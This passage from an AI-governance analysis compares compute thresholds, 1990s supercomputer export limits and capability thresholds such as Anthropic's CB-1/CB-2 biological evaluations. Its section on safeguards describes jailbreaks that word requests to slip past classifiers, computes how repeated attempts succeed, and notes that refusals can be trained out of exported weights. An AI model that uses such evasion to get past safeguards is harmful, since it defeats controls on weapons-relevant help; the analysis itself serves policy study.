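Project C, the protein designer, comes closest to pathogen research, but the 2026 policy would probably not stop it. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous computer-designed organism. In effect, government control starts in the laboratory, where the work again involves physical material, though controls on biological data would start earlier.

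### Leaks in nuclear and biological controls

Nuclear controls have failed too. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The 2012 pathogen policy did not cover coronaviruses. A critic could reasonably conclude that every technology-based control has gaps and that AI differs only in degree.

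Nuclear controls can leak and still cause a long delay. Stolen centrifuge designs saved Pakistan time, but it still needed years to build the centrifuges and enrich the uranium. With software, the delay may be no longer than the download. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, for example, already has the finished model and needs only computers to run it.

Leaks also only reduce a control's coverage. A control on centrifuges can be worthwhile even if it works only half the time, because it burdens few harmless buyers. The key-length limit had poor coverage, since foreigners could write their own encryption, and it also burdened banks and software companies. A control on general AI methods would probably have both problems.

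If the difference is one of degree, it can change. Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006 onward, as they became cheap and common, while rockets became easier to control once missiles and space launchers had diverged. Military AI could diverge from civilian AI in the same way if armed forces come to depend on models trained for particular sensors and weapons. If they mostly adapt the general-purpose models that offices use, military AI will become even harder to distinguish from civilian AI.

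## Thresholds based on computing power

In the 1990s, an official could judge an encryption product by the length of its key. AI methods have no comparable number, but trained models can be measured by the number of operations used to train them. A compute threshold applies only to models whose training exceeded a set number of operations. It does not restrict methods, so a doctoral student may use the same techniques as the largest company.

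Thresholds based on computing power suit general-purpose models better than controls based on techniques, because the most capable models have generally taken the most computation to train.

### Estimating the computation

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

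A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is close to a real case. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024.

Developers choose N and D before training starts, so they know roughly what C will be months before the model exists. An inspector can check the figure against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the example model takes about 65 days to train. If the developer reported only a tenth of the true computation, that would account for about 7 of those days, and the developer would have to explain how the chips were used for the other 58.

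Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula should count only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the right estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is eighteen times too high.

### The European line at 10²⁵

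That mistake would matter in the European Union, where the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The example model would be above this threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is below it.

The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that a model above the threshold is not capable enough to warrant these duties, and the Commission may apply them to a model below it. Publishing the weights does not remove the duties. The Act does not restrict exports, and a company that complies can sell its model anywhere.

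### The American control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set a threshold ten times higher, with a much stricter consequence for reaching it. Its new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. The example model would have been well below the threshold.

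BIS chose to control weights because the rest of a model, including the methods behind it, is hard to protect. Developers often publish their designs and code, and much of what they keep private can be reverse-engineered by rivals. But a rival needs thousands of advanced chips for several months to reproduce the weights.

They used computation as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said they would consider better measures as these became available. They gave two reasons for choosing 10²⁶. Models below that level were already in use around the world and available from foreign developers, so a control on them would not work. Government experts also expected the next generation, at about 10²⁶, to make it much easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

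The entry required a licence for exports to every country. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed allies could use an exception if they met security conditions. BIS would presume that it should refuse licences for most other recipients. The entry also covered models trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips subject to American rules.

The entry was less restrictive than this suggests. It did not apply to deemed exports to employees of American or listed allied companies, so a foreign engineer at an American laboratory could still work on the weights. It also did not restrict the use of a model over the internet, so a foreign customer could still send questions to a controlled model as long as the weights stayed where they were.

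#### Published weights

BIS exempted open-weight models altogether. It knew of none trained above 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best of them less capable than the best private models. It also thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, small companies had built translation tools on them, and independent researchers used them to study safety.

Two notes extended the exemption. One let anyone train a published model further without losing the exemption, up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The other exempted private models trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best published one. The reasoning was that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download.

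The second note made the threshold rise automatically as open-weight models improved, which solved a problem with earlier limits on computers. But the adjustment relied on comparing models on "widely used benchmarks", so officials also had to measure models' ability to apply this compute threshold.

Under the exemption, a company could give its weights to the whole world without a licence, but might need one to send them to a single customer in Poland. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that this would encourage countries outside the favoured group to turn to open-weight models, where Chinese developers were especially active. BIS had little choice if it wanted to leave open publication alone, but the control could then restrict access to an ability only until somebody published a model that had it.

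### From model weights to chips

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the department cited the burden on industry, the harm to American innovation, and resentment among countries given "second-tier" status. None of these is an objection to measuring models by computation. The framework also included worldwide licensing for chips and national quotas, which would have affected far more trade than the control on weights, so the decision not to enforce it is weak evidence about whether 10²⁶ was a sensible threshold.

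The entry remained in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found in May 2026 that the framework was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it had repealed it. The November 2026 rule removed 4E091.

That rule moved the threshold from finished models to the computing power that a foreign data centre supplies. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its regulations. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule considerably narrows that position. It requires a licence to provide Chinese and other restricted customers with "significant" computing power, which means anything above 12 million units of "total processing performance".

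Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The new control therefore applies to much smaller amounts of computing than 4E091 did, although only for certain customers.

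Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single unit. A customer who rents 700 chips from each of five unconnected companies may therefore stay below it. The rule also depends partly on what people use the computing power for. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not consider them the same kind of threat.

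American policy at the end of 2026 restricts hardware and access to it. The government can still restrict a particular model by name, but no entry covers a training method or model weights in general. All five test projects may publish their algorithms as freely as before.

### Limits on fast computers

Governments had already spent decades controlling computers by speed, which American rules in the 1990s measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). But ordinary machines kept getting faster. As early as 1991, a subpanel whose report appears in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* considered fixed limits on supercomputers obsolete and suggested tying the limits to advances in the technology.

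Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, was the most careful attempt to work out where a limit should go. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), set out three premises that must hold for a limit to work: some important security problems require fast computers, countries of concern have the skill and resources to pursue those problems, and the computers have features that allow governments to control them.

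In symbols, a workable threshold has to satisfy

L(t) < T ≤ A

where L(t) is the performance that is widely available at time t, T is the threshold, and A is the least performance that a use of concern needs. If T is below L, the government is trying to control machines that anyone can buy. If T is above A, a weapons designer can do the work on a machine that needs no licence.

The Stanford study estimated L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and projected that it would reach about 7,000 by 1997. Many American security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and others at 10,000 or more. A threshold of 7,000 was therefore suitable in 1995, but would soon protect only the applications that ran at 10,000 or more.

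In January 1996 the government adopted 7,000 as the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China. For military buyers in those countries it chose 2,000, well below the study's estimate of L. Officials could not explain to GAO how they chose that figure.

#### Disputes over L and A

GAO also found that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its estimate of L. The study assumed that a computer becomes uncontrollable once firms have sold it openly for two years, partly because makers lose track of older machines as customers replace them. GAO instead checked foreign suppliers and found that American companies' subsidiaries dominated the market abroad and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. It concluded that Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions. The two estimates differ partly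 because the Stanford study allowed for leaks and resale, while GAO looked at what suppliers would sell.

A was even harder to estimate. The Stanford study considered only what American programmes needed, because the government had not systematically collected data on other countries. According to GAO, officials had identified the performance that countries of concern would need for nuclear weapons, but not for other applications.

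Even for nuclear weapons, A had no single value. A 1998 Department of Energy study found that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS once they had data from their nuclear tests that year. China stood to gain most from fast computers, especially if a treaty banned further testing. A therefore depends on what the user starts with, and for a simple bomb it was already below L.

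#### Raising the limit

The government had to keep raising the limits. It revised them four times between 1993 and February 2000, according to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). The limit for civilian buyers in countries like China rose 27-fold, from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in early 2002. By 2006 the government had also replaced MTOPS with a different measure, as GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) explains.

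Each increase in the threshold made the rule less burdensome. After the 1996 revision, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. The revision also gave exporters more responsibility for judging their customers, and some judged badly or dishonestly. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations.

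Buyers could also assemble a fast computer from slow ones, or buy a machine below the limit and add processors later. By the end of 2000, GAO considered limits on individual machines ineffective because countries could link many weaker computers together. The Stanford group had been less critical in 1998, when it found controls on hardware "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", because few applications by then strongly satisfied all three premises.

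### Why the gap closes faster in AI

BIS used much the same reasoning for 4E091. It in effect estimated L when it stated that models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were already widespread, and A when it raised concerns about the next generation. In the 1990s, though, A was fairly stable for a given weapons calculation on a given set of data. In AI, A falls as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less computation, and L rises as more developers can afford large training runs.

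Suppose that widely available models take 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that a dangerous ability first needs 10²⁶, a 100-fold gap. L grows fourfold a year and A shrinks threefold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 12 each year. It closes after

ln 100 / ln 12 ≈ 1.85 years,

or about 22 months, when both are at about 1.3 × 10²⁵. If only L moved, the gap would last 3.3 years.

The starting figures are invented, but they show why raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Setting T at 10²⁶ misses some dangerous models almost at once, because A immediately starts to fall below it. The fixed threshold that works longest is 1.3 × 10²⁵, where L and A meet after 22 months. After that, no threshold works, because raising T spares more ordinary models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

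In practice, each dangerous ability has its own A, so a threshold can fail for one ability while still working for another that only the largest models have. Regulators can keep raising the threshold to follow the newest models, but they have to accept that each ability will become widely available a year or two later. That delay may be valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair the software flaws that a new model can find.

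### Getting more from less computation

The threefold yearly fall in A is close to the best-known measurement. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The uncertainty range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months.

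Gundlach and colleagues (2025) have since argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of this gain depends on scale. For instance, switching to transformers saves far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. If that is right, progress has been much slower for small models, and A may fall quickly at first and then level off. A small laboratory would then benefit less than average from better algorithms.

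Developers can also use more computation when they run a model instead of when they train it. A model may reason for longer, or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI set of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation per puzzle. A rule based on training computation would treat both versions as the same model. But training and running a model both require chips, so a limit on access to hardware, like the one of November 2026, covers both.

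Distillation takes even less computing power. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability without repeating its training. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with its R1 reasoning model, to train a published 32-billion-parameter model from another company. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition, compared with the 63.6% DeepSeek reported for OpenAI's o1-mini.

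If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the team trained on them twice, the extra training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the approximation C ≈ 6ND. The allowance in 4E091 for further training of published models was at least 13,000 times as large. BIS counted only the operations used to train a model, so the large model's operations would not have counted toward the small model's total.

Specialised models may stay far below these thresholds. Training ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one. The drug-discovery software that proposed thousands of toxic molecules needed far less. A government could set a lower threshold for biological models, but officials would then have to examine the training data as well as count operations.

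In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concludes from such evidence that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support fixed thresholds. This is a strong objection to using a threshold as the final test of whether a model is dangerous.

### Computation as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly agree that computation is a crude measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend it only as a first filter, to choose which models deserve closer examination. They point out that regulators can quantify it, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it at modest cost. Direct tests of ability are more informative, but they can't be run until the model exists.

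Mistakes also matter less when the threshold serves as a filter. If crossing it only means that a company must notify a regulator and run some tests, a false alarm costs a large developer little compared with what it has already spent on training. The European Act works roughly this way, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. The American entry relied much more heavily on the threshold, because for most of the world a model above 10²⁶ faced a presumption of refusal.

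The amount of computation used to train a model is also harder to change than the features in the geospatial software rule. A software maker could remove the marking tool in that rule at any time and lose little. An AI developer who stays ten times below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations gives up significant capability, at least until better algorithms make up the difference. The exact position of the line is still easy to exploit, because a developer can stop just short of it and lose almost nothing.

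None of this helps with a dangerous model that is far below the computing threshold. Such a model won't be sent for testing unless officials have some other reason to look at it.

### Chips that outgrow their limits

Thresholds on hardware have an advantage over thresholds on models because better algorithms do not change a chip's speed. But they can still cover consumer products. Officials aimed the American limits adopted in October 2023 at data centres, and set them to cover chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for playing video games, scores about 5,300, so the limits covered it too. Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China that scored about 4,700.

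Fixed quotas have a similar problem, because each faster chip uses up more of the quota. The 2025 framework would have allowed many countries 790 million units of processing performance through 2027. CSIS calculated that this equalled about 50,000 H100 chips, but only about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300s and perhaps 6,400 chips of the kind it expected in 2027. By the same conversion, the limit in the November 2026 rule equals about 760 H100s but only 200 GB300s. If BIS leaves that limit unchanged, a data centre may eventually exceed it with a few racks of ordinary equipment.

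Governments also change hardware limits for reasons that have little to do with L or A. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register moved some advanced chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. One condition capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of those to American customers. The cap protects American supply but does not depend on what a Chinese laboratory could train with the chips.

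### The five projects under a compute threshold

The figures for projects B and E in the table are rough assumptions about typical systems of their kind.

| Project | Training computation | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faster attention | Small test models only | No | No |
| B: vehicle re-identification | Below 10²¹ FLOP | No | No |
| C: protein design | About 10²⁴ FLOP, if it is as large as ESM3 | No | No |
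| D: theorem proving | Depends on the model that uses the recipe | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| E: missile target recognition | Below 10²¹ FLOP | No | No |

A compute threshold would exempt projects A and B, which most universities would welcome, but it would also exempt E, the only clearly sensitive project. The missile software has to run on a small on-board computer, so its developers have good reason to keep the model small. Project C would also be exempt, whether its users want an enzyme or a toxin.

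Project A makes the threshold less reliable. If its algorithm cuts the compute needed for training by 20%, a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ and falls below the American threshold with its abilities unchanged. No sensible compute rule would restrict the algorithm, yet Project A and thousands of projects like it make the threshold go out of date.

For project D, the result depends on who applies the recipe and to which model. A university group would probably apply it to a published model. Suppose that model has 100 billion parameters, writes 2 trillion tokens of attempted proofs, and then trains on the tenth that succeeded. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP in all, and the training takes 1.2 × 10²³. Even if officials counted both, the total would be far below the 2 × 10²⁵ that 4E091 allowed. A large company could apply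 the same recipe to a model that had already taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That model would have been subject to the American control while the control was in force, and would be subject to the European duties today, whether or not the company applied the recipe.

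## Thresholds based on what a model can do

Regulators count training operations because the count is easy to check and tends to rise with a model's capability. A capability threshold instead applies to any trained model that testers find can do something dangerous. It could cover a small protein model that helps people design toxins and exclude an enormous model that only forecasts the weather.

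Whoever sets the threshold starts from a harm, such as a mass poisoning or an attack on a power grid, and then describes an ability that would make the harm more likely. Testers check the finished model for that ability. If the model has it, rules apply that usually cover how well the developer must protect the weights and who may use the model freely.

AI companies have written the most detailed thresholds of this kind. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy began as a voluntary commitment, but the company now uses the same thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the framework it wrote to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice.

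### A biological threshold, step by step

The harm in this case is a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic defines two abilities that could contribute to it:

- CB-1 is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining a known type of weapon and using it.
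- CB-2 is the ability to stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon.

Both definitions concern what people could achieve with the model and don't mention computation, network design or training data. Much of the testing therefore involves people using the model.

Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and scored its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and 4 meant it provided insights that few experts in the world could offer. They generally used a version without the usual refusals, because refusals would have made its capabilities hard to assess. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while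 a third gave it 0.

Anthropic also paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

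Other tests run automatically. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts.

Anthropic concluded that the model should count as having CB-1, although it could not be fully confident of this, and that the model did not have CB-2. The model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and it made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Some of its figures for doses and yields turned out to be guesses.

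At CB-1, Anthropic screens conversations as they happen with separate programs called classifiers, controls who may be exempt from them, pays people who report ways around them, and guards the model's weights against theft. It also restricted a wider range of dual-use biology, as it had for the earlier Mythos 5, even though neither model had crossed CB-2. The rules therefore tighten somewhat before a model reaches that threshold.

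On 22 September Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold either.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November system card, quotes some of the evidence. In a new planning exercise, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

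### How much judgement the tests need

A model's capability is harder to judge than a valve's dimensions, which an engineer can measure with a calliper to settle whether the valve is on the control list. Three chemists using the same scoring guide could not agree whether Mythos 5.1 was like a knowledgeable colleague or useless.

The automated tests are more consistent, but they are not exact either. When Anthropic recently updated its virology questions to suit newer models, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. A legal limit of 0.58 would have caught only Opus 5 on the old version and only Mythos 5 on the new one. Anthropic sensibly does not let any single score decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but this means a developer cannot know for certain until somebody has weighed all the results.

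In the crop exercise, generalists with the model came close to specialists, which sounds a lot like CB-2, and Anthropic accepts that they largely overcame the gap in expertise in that scenario. But five teams is a small sample, and ordinary plant pathologists are much easier to recruit than the few people the CB-2 definition describes. Anthropic's conclusion seems reasonable, but a stricter regulator could have reached a different one from the same evidence.

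A test can also miss an ability that the model has. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. A low score is therefore less reliable evidence of what a model can do than a high score, because it may only reflect poor testing.

A company that defines its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's (2026) policy change log lists four versions between February and May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for new weapons to fit the threat better. Revision is useful while people are still learning which risks matter. But the company that revises the threshold also runs most of the tests, interprets the results and sells the model. A government could separate these roles, though it would probably revise the definition much more slowly.

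### One model in two forms

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model can restrict the model to internal use. Since June 2026 Anthropic has instead released its most capable model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest pair as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

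If the classifiers flag a question to Fable, a weaker model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged security questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Users who ask about other subjects lose little. On a test of scientific research tasks, for example, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

A rule about a model's weights would have to treat harmless and harmful uses alike, but a classifier checks each request. Using a classifier leaves the model intact and restricts which requests each user may make.

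It is still difficult to decide where to put that line within a subject. Since September, Fable has let every user search source code for security flaws, which is the step that attackers and defenders share. Anthropic has in effect decided that this benefits defenders more than attackers.

#### False alarms

When the first version of Fable came out, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose they triggered in 4% of sessions, and one session in 10,000 was a serious attempt at misuse. Even if the safeguards caught every such attempt, only one in 400 flagged sessions would be an attempt at misuse.

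An export rule with that precision would be very hard to defend. The safeguards can be much less precise than a licence requirement because a false alarm usually means only that the user gets a somewhat worse answer.

Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards still frustrated biologists enough for Anthropic to change them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% but still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If none of the dropped blocks had stopped a real attempt at misuse, the share of blocks that did so rose almost sevenfold. Virologists and toxicologists have to apply for special access.

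#### Getting past the safeguards

The arrangement depends on the classifiers, and people look for "jailbreaks", requests worded so that the safeguards miss them. One such technique prompted the American government's letter restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both were back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

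That is a good result against a single attempt and a weaker one against a patient attacker. If 1% of attempts succeed and each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A company that monitors its users should notice someone making 100 suspicious requests, and Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default for that purpose. The classifier and the monitoring therefore have to work together.

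Both work only while the developer, or a cloud company it trusts, runs the model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. A company that publishes its weights cannot offer two forms, because any user can do the same. Developers can therefore use this arrangement for the most capable private models, but not for the open-weight models that follow them.

### The ENFORCE Act

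Congress considered putting a capability threshold into export law two years before Fable appeared. The ENFORCE Act, a House bill of May 2024, would have let the government require licences for exports of "covered artificial intelligence systems". Brookings reports that the bill's interim definition included any system that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It also included any system that people "could foreseeably" modify to do so, even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing that capability.

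The part about modification makes the definition very broad. Let a(M) be the score of model M on a dangerous task, and T the score at which the risk becomes serious. A plain capability threshold covers M if a(M) ≥ T. The bill would have covered it if

max a(m(M)) ≥ T,

where m ranges over every foreseeable modification, including no change at all. A language model that knows little about weapons today can learn more if someone trains it on the right documents. With enough further training, almost any capable general-purpose model could reach T on some dangerous task. That is why Brookings thought the definition could arguably cover most advanced AI.

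The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, worried that the bill could restrict ordinary products. Face recognition, for example, checks identities in airports and banks, but armies can also use it to track people in a war zone. The bill also allowed controls on systems because of their "technical similarity" to risky ones, which could have included models still under development. The think tank suggested that Congress either name the particular uses it wanted to restrict, such as targeting systems, or restrict the underlying models and let companies sell applications abroad.

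The drafters considered more than a model's current behaviour because a buyer who receives exported weights can often train away the model's refusals cheaply. A test of the model as sold would therefore not show what the buyer could make it do. The bill's treatment of safeguards reflects the same concern. It would have covered Fable and Mythos as one system, and the jailbreak of June 2026 suggests that this was defensible.

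A narrower version could have counted only modifications below a stated cost, much like the 2025 limit on retraining published models. Officials could then at least have tested a model by spending the permitted amount on retraining it and measuring it again.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

BIS had meanwhile asked for advice on how cloud companies might recognise that a customer was training a dangerous model. CSET (2024) replied that computation was probably the best available sign that somebody was training a large model, but that establishing the model's abilities would be hard. A developer may train a model in several rounds, each large enough to notice, and a worrying ability may appear only in the last. Many abilities also depend on how people use the model, and remain unknown until testers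 have examined it at length, or sometimes even after that.

CSET knew of no standard definition of "capabilities of concern". It pointed out that BIS could avoid the issue by treating all large models alike and looking at who the customer was. A cloud company can usually find out where a customer is headquartered, but it has no practical way to test a partly trained model's knowledge of virology.

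### A single number for general ability

Defining every dangerous ability separately is slow, and some abilities will be unexpected. A regulator could instead set a limit on general ability, if there were a good way to measure it.

One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index is useful for following trends but too imprecise for an exact legal threshold. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored about 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range covers about six months of progress at that rate, so regulators could not have told whether the model was above or below a limit of 155.

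On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

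To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might assign 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

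The measure is inexpensive and requires no panel of experts, and developers already track it because the first stage of training consists of reducing it. It also reflects broad competence, since a model needs to know something about law and chemistry to predict legal and chemical writing.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

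The last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at proofs or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put its computing power into reinforcement learning instead. It might use the recipe in project D, for example.

A company can also game a perplexity threshold by changing how its model splits text into tokens. Suppose a model assigns a sentence a probability of 1/64. Its perplexity is 2 if it splits the sentence into six tokens, but 4 if it uses three longer ones. The model looks much weaker with three tokens, although it predicts the sentence equally well. Testers can prevent this by counting characters instead of tokens. It is harder to stop a company from making its model slightly worse at predicting the test text, which need not make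 the model any worse at practical tasks.

A general measure of ability also suits some purposes better than others. Altman and Brockman were concerned about people losing control of AI far more capable than they are, and overall ability is at least the right thing to measure for that risk. A country that wants to restrict AI help with biological weapons would still need to test what a model can do in biology.

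### Judging research before the model exists

All of these measurements require a trained model, but a university or funder has to decide about a project when it is still a proposal. This is the main limitation of capability thresholds for research policy. The evidence is available only after the money has been spent. If the team publishes the model's weights on the day it finishes, the evidence also comes too late to restrict them.

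Forecasting can supply some of the evidence earlier. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for predicting how well language models will do at long practical tasks. Some predict a test score directly from the computation used in training or from the model's release date. Others first predict a measure of general ability, then use it to predict the score. The researchers backtested the methods by making forecasts from older data and comparing them with known results.

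Such forecasts work as long as the trend holds. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Extending the earlier trend for two years would have predicted only about half of the actual rise. Thresholds depend on individual abilities, which may improve less regularly than an average of many tests.

Anthropic has had this difficulty with its own policy. The first version called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it could not confidently predict how abilities would change over such an increase and had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its analysis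 of misaligned models.

If reviewers cannot reliably predict far ahead, they can make a series of shorter forecasts. Under staged review, a project gets permission for a small trial, then for a larger one if the results look safe, and finally for release. Large developers already test several versions of a model during training. If a company tested at 10²⁴ operations and again each time the total doubled, a run of 10²⁶ would need eight tests, including one at the end. The model would then never go through more than one doubling without being tested for dangerous abilities. Automated tests could keep up with this schedule, but 16-hour exercises with panels of biologists probably could not.

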